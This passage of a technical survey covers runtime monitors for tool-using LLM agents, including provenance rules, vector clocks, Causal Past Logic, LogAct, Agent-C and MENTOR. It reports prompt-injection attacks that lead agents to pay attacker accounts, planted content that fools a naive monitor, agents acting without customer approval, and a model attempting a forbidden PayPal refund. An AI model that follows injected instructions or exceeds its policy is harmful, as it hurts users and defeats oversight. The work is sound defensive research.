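An automaton that reads only tool names, like the one Cho and colleagues built, cannot distinguish these runs, and neither can a rule that checks only the last call. The known-payee monitor keeps a set of accounts that appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. The supplier's account enters this set at the second call, but the attacker's never does.

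On the GPT-4o banking runs, replacing the generic payment rule with the known-payee rule had this effect:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| every payment needs approval | 79.2% (456 of 576) | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| the payee must be known | 70.0% (403 of 576) | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

These rates are lower than the ones for the whole set because the generic payment rule is only one of the five. False alarms fell by almost half, but 53 more attacks went undetected. A similar rule for emails, which accepts only recipients in the user's contacts or calendar, had a smaller effect. It lowered the false alarm rate from 15.2% to 10.9% and the detection rate from 42.5% to 39.2%.

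The drop from 11 alarms to 6 in 25 harmless runs is weak evidence, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless banking runs from all the recorded models. The known-payee rule removed 75 alarms and added none. They report a p-value of 5.3 × 10⁻²³ from McNemar's test. This is 2 × (1/2)⁷⁵, the probability that all 75 changed verdicts would go the same way if both directions were equally likely.

This p-value is less informative than it looks. The known-payee rule fires only where the payment rule also fires, so it can never add an alarm, and even six removed alarms would have given a p-value of 0.03. The 700 runs are also not independent, because different models repeat the same small set of tasks. The size of the effect is more useful. The false alarm rate fell by 10.7 percentage points (75 of 700 runs), about half the 20-point drop for GPT-4o alone. Among the 22 sets of recordings without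 a defense, the rate fell in 20 and stayed the same in two.

The harmless runs probably include the attackers' goals, given to the agent as normal requests. Debenedetti and colleagues list 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals for banking, and 40 and six for the workspace suite. The totals, 25 and 46, match Kekatos and colleagues' counts of harmless runs. One of the banking goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and most users would want an alarm for that. The known-payee rule still flagged six harmless banking runs, so its false alarm rate on the 16 ordinary tasks could be anywhere from 0% to 38%, depending on how many of the six were attacker goals.

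### Can the monitor trust its own log?

The known-payee rule is only as reliable as the record of where an account number came from (its provenance). An attacker who can write to that record can attack the monitor without deceiving the agent any further. In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, planted content defeated a naive provenance check on 94% to 99% of the runs the check had flagged.

To fix this, they accept a value only if it came back from a lookup that the agent issued. In temporal logic, p becomes known at an event if that event is a result containing p and the event just before it was the matching lookup. In the shop, a customer's card would count as known if get_order returned it in reply to the agent's own call.

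With this change, none of the planted content in the tests worked. Detection and false alarms stayed the same, at 403 of 576 attacks and 6 of 25 harmless runs in banking. The naive and improved rules therefore look equally good on ordinary recordings, and the difference shows only in a test that attacks the monitor.

The remedy has limits:

- It fails if the attacker controls the tool that the agent queries, or can forge the lookup as well as the result.
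- The tests covered one family of attacks, and a determined attacker might find another.
- The formula expects each result directly after its lookup. An agent that starts several lookups at once would need an identifier that links each result to its call.

Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions: a trusted contact must have existed before the session, an approval must apply to the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must always be confirmed. They could not test these because none of the collections records the necessary information.

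The reliability of provenance also depends on who records it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) has the agent report the sources of each argument along with its tool call, but the monitor does not fully trust these reports. An agent under an attacker's influence could name the wrong source. The program that executes the tools can more reliably record what each tool returned.

### Which argument the value ends up in

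A strict provenance rule would also block useful work. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to her boss. The text of the email has to come from the web page, but the recipient's address must not. A rule that treats the call as a whole must either forbid the email or allow an address taken from the page.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, solve this with PACT, a monitor that checks each argument separately. Every value carries a set of origins O and a trust level τ. When the agent combines two values, PACT keeps all the origins and the lower trust level:

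merge(⟨O₁, τ₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)⟩

If the agent mixes a sentence from the user with one from a web page, the result is only as trustworthy as the page. Each argument has a minimum trust level that depends on its role. An email body may have low trust, but recipients, commands and passwords need high trust.

PACT made no mistakes on the diagnostic tests when it was given the correct origins and roles. When it had to infer them, it stopped every AgentDojo attack on the three strongest of five models, but the agents completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of their tasks. On 20 real tools, it inferred roles correctly 87.1% of the time and origins 77.4% of the time. Fan and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is inferring origins and roles, since the check itself is simple. Logging the origin of each value would make much of that inference unnecessary.

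Good provenance doesn't show that a value is the one the user wanted. For example, a user asks the agent to send a report to her manager, and the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, but the address is wrong. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) built 50 such test cases in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, and a check based only on provenance let all 50 through.

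Ameur and colleagues' own system, IntentFlow, also compares the important arguments with a list of what the user authorized. In the same test, it blocked all 50 attacks and allowed all 50 harmless tasks, but they gave it the correct list for each task. In practice, a language model would have to extract this list from the user's request, and they do not report how accurately it does so. The known-payee rule has the same gap, since it raises no alarm if the agent pays the wrong supplier and that supplier appears in the transaction history.

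### What a missing clock costs

The three collections record the order of the calls but not when they happened. A monitor can therefore check whether a user gave consent at any point before an export, but not whether she did so within the last 24 hours.

Kekatos and colleagues demonstrate this with a short log that they wrote themselves. All of its events concern the same record.

| Hour | Event | Age of the latest consent | Verdict with a clock | Verdict from order alone |
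|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent | – | – | – |
| 12 | export | 12 hours | allowed | undecided |
| 48 | export | 48 hours | violation | undecided |
| 50 | new consent | – | – | – |
| 60 | export | 10 hours | allowed | undecided |

The exports at hours 12 and 48 are identical except for the time. With timestamps, MonPoly correctly allows the first and reports the second. Without them, a monitor can check only whether a consent came earlier, which is true of both exports. It can still detect a violation from the order of events if no consent came before the export.

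Dropping the time limit and requiring consent at any earlier point would let the export at hour 48 pass. Counting events instead of hours does not help either, for the same reason ProbGuard's countdown could not check the ten-minute stove rule.

Two more rules in the study depend on elapsed time. One allows at most two operations of a device within six hours, and the other requires an authorization less than eight hours old. MonPoly correctly judged all the examples and 1,400 synthetic traces, 200 for each of seven rules. Because Kekatos and colleagues wrote these logs to fit the rules, the results show that MonPoly implements time limits correctly, but not how often real agents act on expired consent or how many false alarms such a rule would cause.

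A slightly wrong clock causes a milder form of the same problem. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues point out in *On Real-Time Monitoring with Imprecise Timestamps* (2014) that real-time monitors assume exact timestamps, so it is unclear whether their verdicts are correct when clocks are imprecise. In *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (2023), a survey of monitoring with incomplete logs, Taleb, Hallé and Khoury describe one solution, which is to replace each timestamp τ with an interval from τ − δ to τ + δ, where δ is the largest possible error.

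Suppose the consent and the export are logged 23 hours and 50 minutes apart, and each timestamp may be off by 15 minutes. The true gap is between 23 hours 20 minutes and 24 hours 20 minutes, so the export may or may not be a violation. Some of the monitors in the survey return a third verdict, "inconclusive", in such cases. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that MonPoly has only two. A cautious system could treat a doubtful consent as expired and ask the user again.

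Even exact timestamps are useful only if the clocks are synchronized, and when several agents run on different machines, some events may have no common order.

### Why an agent with one user message never gets an approval

An approval is a user's agreement to an action the agent has proposed. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start of the run, before the agent has proposed anything. The agent then works alone until it finishes. The user never has a chance to approve a payment, so better logging could not recover the missing approvals.

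The user's first message can authorize an action in advance, as "Please pay the December bill" permits a payment. But the user wrote it before the agent opened the bill, so she has not agreed to the account number or amount in it. In an injection attack, the attacker often changes these details.

Kekatos and colleagues checked whether agent recordings in general lack approvals. They searched tool names and user messages in AgentDojo and STAC, then in 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark.

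| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the decisive call | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

The decisive call is the harmful one in STAC and one that changes the database in τ-bench. STAC has several user messages per run, and a strict search found words of permission in 39 of the 483 chains. Permission could have made a difference only before the harmful step, and it came that early in only three of the 39.

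The high share in τ-bench comes from its rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a company policy that requires it to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before any cancellation, change, return or exchange. A language model plays the customer and can answer. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a monitor has to find the approvals in the conversation.

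About 88.7% of the τ-bench runs contain a call that changes the database and therefore needs the customer's approval. The search found an approval in about 59% of these runs. In the rest, either the agent did not ask for approval or the search did not recognize the customer's answer. The benchmark's score cannot be used to tell which happened, because it compares the final database with the correct one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks after processing a return without the customer's confirmation.

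On τ-bench, the rule "no change without approval" would thus separate some runs from others, which it never does on AgentDojo. But τ-bench contains no labeled attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection there. They suggest combining conversations like those in τ-bench with attack labels like those in AgentDojo.

Even a recorded "yes" can be too vague. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a 60-dollar refund to the customer's original card, she agrees, and the agent then sends the money to a different card. A rule that requires only some earlier approval would accept this. The rule has to compare the payee p and the amount m:

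always ∀p ∀m (transfer(p, m) → once approved(p, m))

MFOTL can express this easily. The difficulty is that the log must state what the customer's "yes" referred to.

### Twelve fields for each event

To make such rules testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields. The field names below are theirs, and the entries show how the shop might fill them in for a refund.

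| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 1 December 2026, 14:05:12 |
| actor | refund agent |
| tool | issue_refund |
| action | payment |
| object | order 5127 |
| recipient | the card used for the order |
| source | result of the agent's get_order call |
| approval_id | number of the customer's "yes" to this refund |
| session_id | number of this conversation |
| state_before | paid, delivered |
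| state_after | refunded |
| trust_domain | the shop's own database |

The existing collections record the tool and the kind of action, and in some runs the object and the recipient. They have no clock times, approval numbers, session numbers, states or trust domains. Kekatos and colleagues argue that recording these would take little extra work, because the program that runs the agent already has them all when it calls a tool.

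Each missing field rules out a kind of check. Without timestamps, rules cannot have time limits, and without the session number, a monitor cannot check whether a contact existed before the conversation began. A record of the state before the call would have exposed the double refund in the train-ticket system that MINES examined.

Provenance rules depend most on the source field. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in LLM agents, recommends recording links in the other direction too, from each tool result to the later steps that used it. If a team discovers that a web page contained false information, such links would let it find every payment or email that relied on the page.

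## Causal Past Logic: agents without a shared clock

Causal Past Logic (CPL), a temporal logic from May 2026, is designed for agents that work at the same time on different machines, whose events may therefore have no single order. Its rules refer only to events that the agent making a decision could have learned about.

### A withdrawal that arrives too late

Suppose a company uses three agents to update its website. A reviewer checks each new version, a coordinator passes on the approved ones, and a deployer puts them online. The reviewer approves version 7, then notices a flaw and withdraws the approval at 10:02. The deployer puts version 7 online at 10:03 and receives the message about the withdrawal at 10:04.

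A log that merges all events by time lists the withdrawal before the deployment. A monitor that checks the rule "always (deploy → (not withdrawn) since approved)" against this log therefore reports a violation. But the deployer could not have followed the rule, because at 10:03 it had no way to detect the withdrawal.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that depends on messages instead of clock time. Event a happened before event b if at least one of these is true:

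- a and b belong to the same agent, and a came first;
- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt;
- a happened before some other event that happened before b.

This is also called the causal order, because a can have influenced b only if a happened before b. If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent. A chain of messages leads from the approval through the coordinator to the deployment, so the approval happened before the deployment. The withdrawal and the deployment are concurrent, regardless of their timestamps.

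### Vector clocks

A vector clock lets a program determine the causal order. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent in the group, all starting at 0, and updates them as follows:

1. At each of its own events, it adds 1 to its own counter.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches a copy of all its counters.
3. When it receives a message, it first raises each of its counters to the value in the message if that is higher, then adds 1 to its own.

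| Event | What happens | Reviewer | Coordinator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | reviewer approves version 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | reviewer sends the approval to the coordinator | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c1 | coordinator receives the approval | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| c2 | coordinator asks the deployer to deploy version 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| r3 | reviewer withdraws the approval | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| r4 | reviewer sends the withdrawal to the deployer | 4 | 0 | 0 |
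| d1 | deployer receives the coordinator's request | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| d2 | deployer deploys version 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| d3 | deployer receives the withdrawal | 4 | 2 | 3 |

At d2, the reviewer's counter is 2, so the deployer can know of the reviewer's first two events but not of the withdrawal, which is the third. One event happened before another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. The counters are (3, 0, 0) at r3 and (2, 2, 2) at d2. The first counter is higher at r3 and the other two are higher at d2, so the events are concurrent.

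Without reliable timestamps, a program that merges the three logs could put these nine events in any of the 15 orders consistent with the causal order. In one of them, the deployment comes before the withdrawal, so the monitor would report no violation.

Merged logs can also mislead a miner. If a test agent and a security agent work in parallel and the tests always finish first, a miner that uses templates such as "a only after b" will infer that a security result may come only after a test result. Vector clocks would show that the two events are concurrent, so the miner could drop the rule.

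Vector clocks track only the messages that carry them. In Lamport's example, someone makes a request on one computer, then phones a friend, who makes a request on another. The computers have no record of the call, so they can't determine which request came first. Similarly, if the reviewer writes its withdrawal in a shared document and the deployer reads it there, the clocks don't record the connection unless the document carries the counters. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) proves that if one operation finishes before another starts but no information passes between them, vector clocks cannot show which came first.

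### A rule for the deployer

CPL extends ZipperGen, a Python framework that Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) introduced in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. A programmer writes one workflow for the whole group of agents, and ZipperGen derives a separate program for each agent. Every branch and loop has an owner, the agent that decides how to continue. ZipperGen adds messages that send the decision to the other agents that need it. Bollig and colleagues prove that the resulting programs cannot deadlock, meaning the agents never all get stuck waiting for each other's messages.

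If the workflow puts an action after a human approval, the separate programs keep that order. However, a fixed order does not help when a reviewer changes its mind. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, therefore lets programmers write CPL formulas as guards, which are conditions that the owner of a branch checks before choosing it. CPL has the usual "and", "or" and "not", and four ways to refer to earlier events:

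- "previous φ" is true if φ was true at the same agent's previous event;
- "φ since ψ" has its usual past-time meaning, but covers only one agent's events;
- "@A(φ)" is true if φ is true at the latest event of agent A that is visible to the agent evaluating the formula;
- "@A.x" is the value of the variable x at that event.

An event is visible if it happened before the current one or is the current one. The deployer's guard could be:

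@Reviewer(status ≠ withdrawn since status = approved) and @Reviewer.version = version

The second part checks that the reviewer's decision concerns the version that the deployer is about to put online. The guard has these values:

| Deployer's event | Latest visible reviewer event | Reviewer's status there | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| d2 | r2 | approved | true |
| d3 | r4 | withdrawn | false |

The deployer therefore puts version 7 online at d2. If it planned to install the same version on a second server after d3, the guard would stop it. In Bollig's own example, an agent similarly merges a code change because the tests have passed, while the message about a later failure is still on its way.

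"Since" is useful when the reviewer starts an additional check and changes its status to "checking", because this change should not cancel the approval. If "approved" and "withdrawn" were the only statuses, the guard could require the latest status to be "approved".

It also matters whether "since" is inside or outside the brackets. Suppose the reviewer approves the version, withdraws the approval and then starts a new check. The deployer hears from the reviewer only after the approval and again after the new check starts, so it sees the status go from "approved" to "checking". With "since" outside the brackets, the formula covers only the deployer's events, and the deployer would wrongly treat the approval as valid. Inside the brackets, "since" covers the reviewer's history, which includes the withdrawal.

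If no reviewer event is visible, any condition on the reviewer is false, so the guard above blocks the deployment. But the negation "not @Reviewer(status = withdrawn)" is then true, so a deployer using it as a guard could put a version online that nobody had reviewed.

### What the messages carry

The deployer can evaluate the guard without the reviewer's full history. At each of its events, the reviewer computes whether its approval still stands, using the same update rule for "since" as a single-agent monitor. Its messages carry the result along with its current version number and vector clock. The coordinator stores this information and passes it on, so the deployer learns at d1 that the approval stood at r2.

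When a message arrives, the deployer compares the message's counter for each agent with the one it has stored. If the message's counter is higher, the deployer replaces everything it has stored about that agent. Otherwise it keeps what it has. For example, if another message from the coordinator arrives after d3 with the reviewer's counter still at 2, the deployer keeps the withdrawal, because its stored counter for the reviewer is already 4.

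Bollig proves that an agent using this method always gets the value that the logic defines for the formula at that event. This holds mainly because each agent's events are in a fixed order. The coordinator and the deployer each know an initial part of the reviewer's history. The longer part always contains the shorter one, so an agent only needs to keep the higher counter and the information that belongs to it. The proof has been checked in Lean, a proof assistant. The method builds on *Efficient Decentralized Monitoring of Safety in Distributed Systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004), in which a process can also refer to what it knows of other processes' states.

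An agent stores only the latest information about each other agent, so the number of stored entries doesn't grow with the length of the run. It does grow with the number of agents and conditions, as Bollig's measurements show:

| Guard | Agents | Slowest type of event | Added to each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| code review | 4 | 0.07 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 16 conditions | 2 | 0.16 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 16 conditions | 32 | 0.56 ms | 17.0 KB |
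| 128 conditions on 128 variables | 8 | 2.98 ms | 58.0 KB |

These times exclude encoding and sending the messages, but the overhead is still likely to be negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

Bollig also asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to write two workflows with guards from short descriptions, three times each. All six final workflows gave the expected results. In one run, the model first put "since" outside the brackets, but its own tests exposed the mistake. These experiments show that the guards add little overhead and that a model can write simple ones. They don't measure how often real agents act on outdated approvals, or how much harm the guards would prevent.

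CPL cannot express time limits, and unlike metric first-order temporal logic, it cannot state a rule "for every" file or customer. It also relies on the information the agents' programs attach to messages, so if the reviewer's program records a failed check as an approval, the deployer's guard will be true.

### When a visible approval is not enough

In the example, the deployer evaluated its guard correctly, but a flawed version still went online. Bollig points out that a stricter policy requires additional synchronization between the agents. The deployer could ask the reviewer whether version 7 is still approved, but the reviewer might say yes and withdraw its approval a second later. To rule this out, the reviewer would have to promise not to withdraw until the deployment finished. The deployer would then have to wait for an answer before every deployment, and could not deploy while the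 reviewer was offline.

The same problem arises when agents share a database instead of exchanging messages. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) calls it a "stale-generation" anomaly, in which one agent reads a value, another changes it, and the first then writes a result based on the old value. The definition depends on the relative times of the read and the two writes, so detecting the anomaly requires a common order for these operations.

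### LogAct: writing down the action first

Lamport showed that agents can also agree on a single order of all events that is consistent with the causal order. A shared log provides such an order by giving every entry a position. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, use one to check an agent's actions before they run:

1. The model proposes an action, and LogAct writes it to the log as an intention.
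2. Voters, which can be fixed rules or language models, read the intention and add their votes.
3. A decider reads the votes and writes either "commit" or "abort".
4. After a "commit", an executor carries out the action and writes the result to the log.

In LogAct, each agent has its own log, shared by the components that propose, check and execute its actions. Other agents can add messages to it. If the reviewer's withdrawal arrives while the deployment is waiting for votes, the deployer's model won't read it until after the deployment, because LogAct holds back new messages while an action is pending. A voter that reads messages could still reject the deployment, but only if it votes after the withdrawal reaches the log. In the example, the withdrawal is still on its way, so LogAct cannot stop the deployment either.

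LogAct's basic safety guarantee assumes that the voters make no mistakes and that only the agent changes its environment. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that other programs and users usually change it too. The environment may then change between the vote and the action, so a voter can't rely on how it looks when voting, but it can check that the action contains its own safeguard. For example, it could approve "deploy version 7 if its approval is still valid", provided that the deployment service checks the approval and starts the deployment in one indivisible step. This would also solve the reviewer's problem if the approval were stored where the service can check it.

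The team tested LogAct on AgentDojo with a model from 2024:

| Voters | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| fixed rules, which a language model can overrule | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |

The agent used 13% more tokens with both voters than with none. The remaining attacks only made the agent give a particular answer, so there was no action to block. The attack figures are probably too optimistic for new attacks, because a language model wrote the rules after examining the same model's runs on the benchmark. AgentDojo has only one agent per run, so the test provides no evidence about conflicts between agents. Balakrishnan and colleagues leave methods for coordinating several agents to future work.

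### AgentTrails: working out dependencies afterwards

CPL and LogAct both require changes to the program that runs the agents. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, instead reconstruct which steps depended on which from an ordinary chronological log. Their program extracts identifiers such as file names, web addresses and record numbers from each tool result. It links the result to a later call if one of these identifiers appears in the call's arguments:

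K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(cᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i

Here K(eⱼ) is the set of identifiers in the result of call j, and refs(cᵢ) is the set of identifiers in the arguments of call i. AgentTrails also uses weaker evidence, such as a search term that appears in both places. A language model can then suggest changes to the links, and the program rejects any change that contradicts the order of the log.

This method needs no special recording and doesn't slow the agent down, but it can only explain a harmful action after it has happened. It can miss a dependency if the agent acts on a result without repeating anything from it. Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 traces as a first test set. They call the preliminary results promising but give no accuracy figures. *AgentTrace* takes a similar approach to logs from several agents. It starts from an error, follows the reconstructed links backward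 and ranks the possible causes without a language model.

The order of the log becomes a problem when AgentTrails processes a merged log from several agents. Suppose the approval of version 7 is numbered A31, and this number appears in the results of the approval and the withdrawal and in the arguments of the deployment call. In the merged log, both results come before the deployment, so AgentTrails would link both to it, as though the deployer had known about the withdrawal and ignored it. If the log included vector clocks, AgentTrails could reject the link from the withdrawal, because the deployer's clock at d2 covers only the reviewer's first two events.

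## Agent-C, MENTOR and AgentLTL: checking calls before they run

AgentTrails works from finished logs, but to prevent a harmful action, a program has to check each tool call before the call runs. The rules for this check can come from a written policy or from a miner. For example, the mined rule "a refund only after a verification" can be used unchanged to check a live agent. The program adds the proposed call to the trace, evaluates the rule on the extended trace, and then runs or refuses the call.

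An agent whose call is refused still needs a way to continue the task. Agent-C makes the model generate a different call, while MENTOR also suggests one that would move the task forward. With AgentLTL, a developer can use the same rules to refuse calls, score finished runs and train the model.

### Agent-C: rules as formulas

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C around a small rule language with five basic forms. P and Q stand for tools, and φ and ψ for conditions on their calls:

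| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | every call to P satisfies φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | at least one call to P satisfies φ |
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call to P that satisfies φ has an earlier call to Q that satisfies ψ |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | every call to P that satisfies φ has a later call to Q that satisfies ψ |
| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | the run contains a call to P that satisfies φ and a later call to Q that satisfies ψ |

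A condition can use a call's arguments and, in a "Before" rule, the result of the earlier call. It can also use current data from the company's systems, through read-only functions that the tools' developers provide. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. The shop's identity rule would become:

∀t (tool(t) = issue_refund → ∃u < t (tool(u) = verify_identity and match(u) = true and customer(u) = owner(order(t))))

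In words, every refund at time t requires an earlier successful verification of the customer who owns the order. The last condition catches an agent that verifies customer C88 and then refunds an order belonging to C91, a case the one-bit monitor missed.

Agent-C passes the formulas to Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Such a program looks for values that make a formula true, including formulas about numbers and text. If τ describes the trace with the proposed call and Ψ stands for all the rules, Agent-C allows the call only if Z3 finds that

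τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable

This means the run can still continue in some way that satisfies every rule. Requiring every possible continuation to satisfy them would be too strict, because the agent could always break a rule later. If Z3 finds no solution within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call.

### A refund to the wrong account

In one τ-bench test, a customer paid for an order by credit card but wants the refund sent to her PayPal account, and threatens to complain if the agent refuses. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still tried to send the money to PayPal. The Agent-C rule requires that

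payment_method_same(order, payment) = true or payment contains "gift_card"

With Agent-C, the request goes as follows:

1. The model generates a call to the return tool with the order number and the account paypal_9497703.
2. Agent-C looks up the order's original payment method, and the function payment_method_same returns "false".
3. The account's name doesn't contain "gift_card" either. No later event can repair this, so the formula is unsatisfiable.
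4. Agent-C discards the call before it runs, and the model tries again.
5. The agent declines the PayPal refund and passes the case to a human.

When a call fails a check, Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt if the model is run by a commercial provider, because these providers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens. With an open-weight model, it can backtrack, deleting only the faulty part of the output and generating again from there. It deletes one argument if a value has the wrong type, or the whole call if a rule is broken. In a test with the small model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, backtracking reduced the average output from 600 to 359 tokens per use of Agent-C and raised the share of completed tasks from 36.5% to 42.1%.

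The formula in this example is looser than the policy. It accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so this condition alone would allow a refund to another customer's gift card.

### A perfect score and its price

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They counted a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model | Domain | Runs that followed the rules, without Agent-C | Tasks completed, without Agent-C | Tasks completed, with Agent-C |
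|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Every run with Agent-C followed the rules, which the method guarantees by blocking any call that would break one. The result shows that the software works, but not that the formulas match the policy.

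The increases in completed tasks are harder to interpret. Without Agent-C, a run that reached the right result but broke a rule counts as a failure, so some of the improvement comes from how completion is defined. Preventing a violation also doesn't always lead to a completed task. Claude broke a rule in 30% of airline runs without Agent-C, but adding Agent-C raised its completion rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

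Agent-C increased the average time per task for Qwen3-32B by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds. It also requires a record of the customer's consent, which τ-bench's tools don't provide, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool, action_confirmed, that records the customer's "yes" in the trace. Because the agent calls this tool itself, a model that misunderstands the customer's answer could record an approval the customer never gave.

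### MENTOR: marking useful and unsafe calls

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic for the order of calls and the duties an agent must fulfill before it stops, and a solver to check the calls' arguments.

MENTOR turns the order rules into a finite graph before the agent starts. The graph describes a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. The environment is a player because the agent can't control results such as whether an identity check succeeds. At each point in the graph, MENTOR marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress.

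Suppose the shop requires the agent to issue exactly one refund, after verifying the customer and before closing the ticket. If the verification fails, no refund is due. The graph would then contain these marks:

| Situation | verify_identity | issue_refund | close_ticket | end the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing done yet | progress | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| customer verified | safe | progress | unsafe | unsafe |
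| verification failed | safe | unsafe | safe | progress |
| refund issued | safe | unsafe | safe | progress |

Closing the ticket early breaks no rule at that moment, but it makes the required refund impossible. MENTOR can block such calls because it computes in advance the states from which the agent can still satisfy every rule.

The graph covers only tools and a finite set of conditions. It can't have a separate branch for every amount or card number, because there are infinitely many. ProbGuard deals with this by reducing values to a few predicates. MENTOR instead treats each argument as a variable in a formula, such as:

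amount > 0 and amount ≤ 60 and payee = original card

If the agent proposes a refund of 90 dollars, Z3 can reject the call and find a permitted value. In one test task, MENTOR replaced "business" with "economy" in a flight booking. A permitted value may still be wrong. A refund of 1 dollar would also satisfy the formula above, so the rules or the trace must specify how much the customer is owed.

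Anand and colleagues found that SOP-Bench, a collection of office procedures, scored tool calls without checking their arguments. When Qwen3 ran the patient-intake tasks without MENTOR, 68% of the runs scored as successful had registered a patient with details that contradicted earlier lookups.

### Advice as text or masked tokens

MENTOR can deliver its decisions in two ways. In the simpler one, when MENTOR blocks a call, it returns a message in place of the tool's result. For example, if the agent tries to issue a refund too early, the message cites the rule and suggests calling verify_identity first. If a call is allowed but the agent still has duties to carry out, MENTOR adds a reminder to the result.

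The other way changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens. MENTOR masks tokens that lead only to unsafe calls, which means it sets their probability to zero. It raises the probability of tokens that lead to useful calls from p to p + ηb, where η is 0.5 and b increases each time the agent puts off the useful call. MENTOR then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the next token would start issue_refund with probability 0.7, verify_identity with 0.1 and another safe call with 0.2. Masking the refund and boosting the verification changes these values to 0, 0.6 and 0.2, which rescale to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. If issue_store_credit were allowed, MENTOR could not mask the shared beginning "issue_" and would have to wait until the names differ.

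Masking requires access to the model's probabilities and separate code for different models' tool-call formats. MENTOR also has to check the finished call, because two arguments can each be acceptable but break a rule together.

Masking can help a model that ignores written advice. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to check a food inventory before giving a patient something to eat. After receiving the text message with this instruction, the model kept trying to hand over milk and never checked. With masking, it couldn't generate the call to hand over milk, so it checked the inventory and then gave the patient cheese.

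Anand and colleagues compared both methods on 191 tasks from MANTRA, a benchmark of written procedures, with five runs per task. These are the average success rates across its four domains:

| Agent | No checks | AgentSpec | MENTOR, text | MENTOR, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 33% | 55% | 57% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 56% | 72% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46% | 48% | 66% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 62% | 65% | 68% | 65% |

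Text worked better for every model except Llama. The commercial model GPT-5.4 mini also improved with text advice. In the retail domain, the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 21% to 40%.

The size of the gains is uncertain because the paper's tables give different results. In a domain about treating patients, Gemma without MENTOR completed 23% of tasks in all five runs according to one table and 42% according to another. Both tables show a large improvement with text advice.

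MENTOR's text advice added little time. On retail tasks, Llama took 0.51 seconds per proposed call without MENTOR, 0.80 with text advice and 2.18 with masking. With masking, it also proposed 23 calls per task instead of 10.

### The model that reads the results

A solver can't use a free-text reply like "We couldn't find anyone at that address", so MENTOR uses a separate language model, the labeler, to translate text into a form the solver can use. Before the first call, the labeler turns the user's request into a structured record, such as a refund request with an order number. After a call that returns free text, it chooses one label from a short list, such as "verified" or "not verified", or chooses none.

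The rest of the check follows fixed rules, but a wrong label leads to a wrong decision. In the patient-treatment domain, Gemma completed 79% of tasks in all three runs when GPT-4.1 did the labeling, but only 7% when Gemma labeled the text itself. Using a 4-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4.1's labels raised this to 60%. The choice of labeler mattered much less in the retail domain. Labeling with GPT-4.1 cost between 0.3 and 1.2 cents per task.

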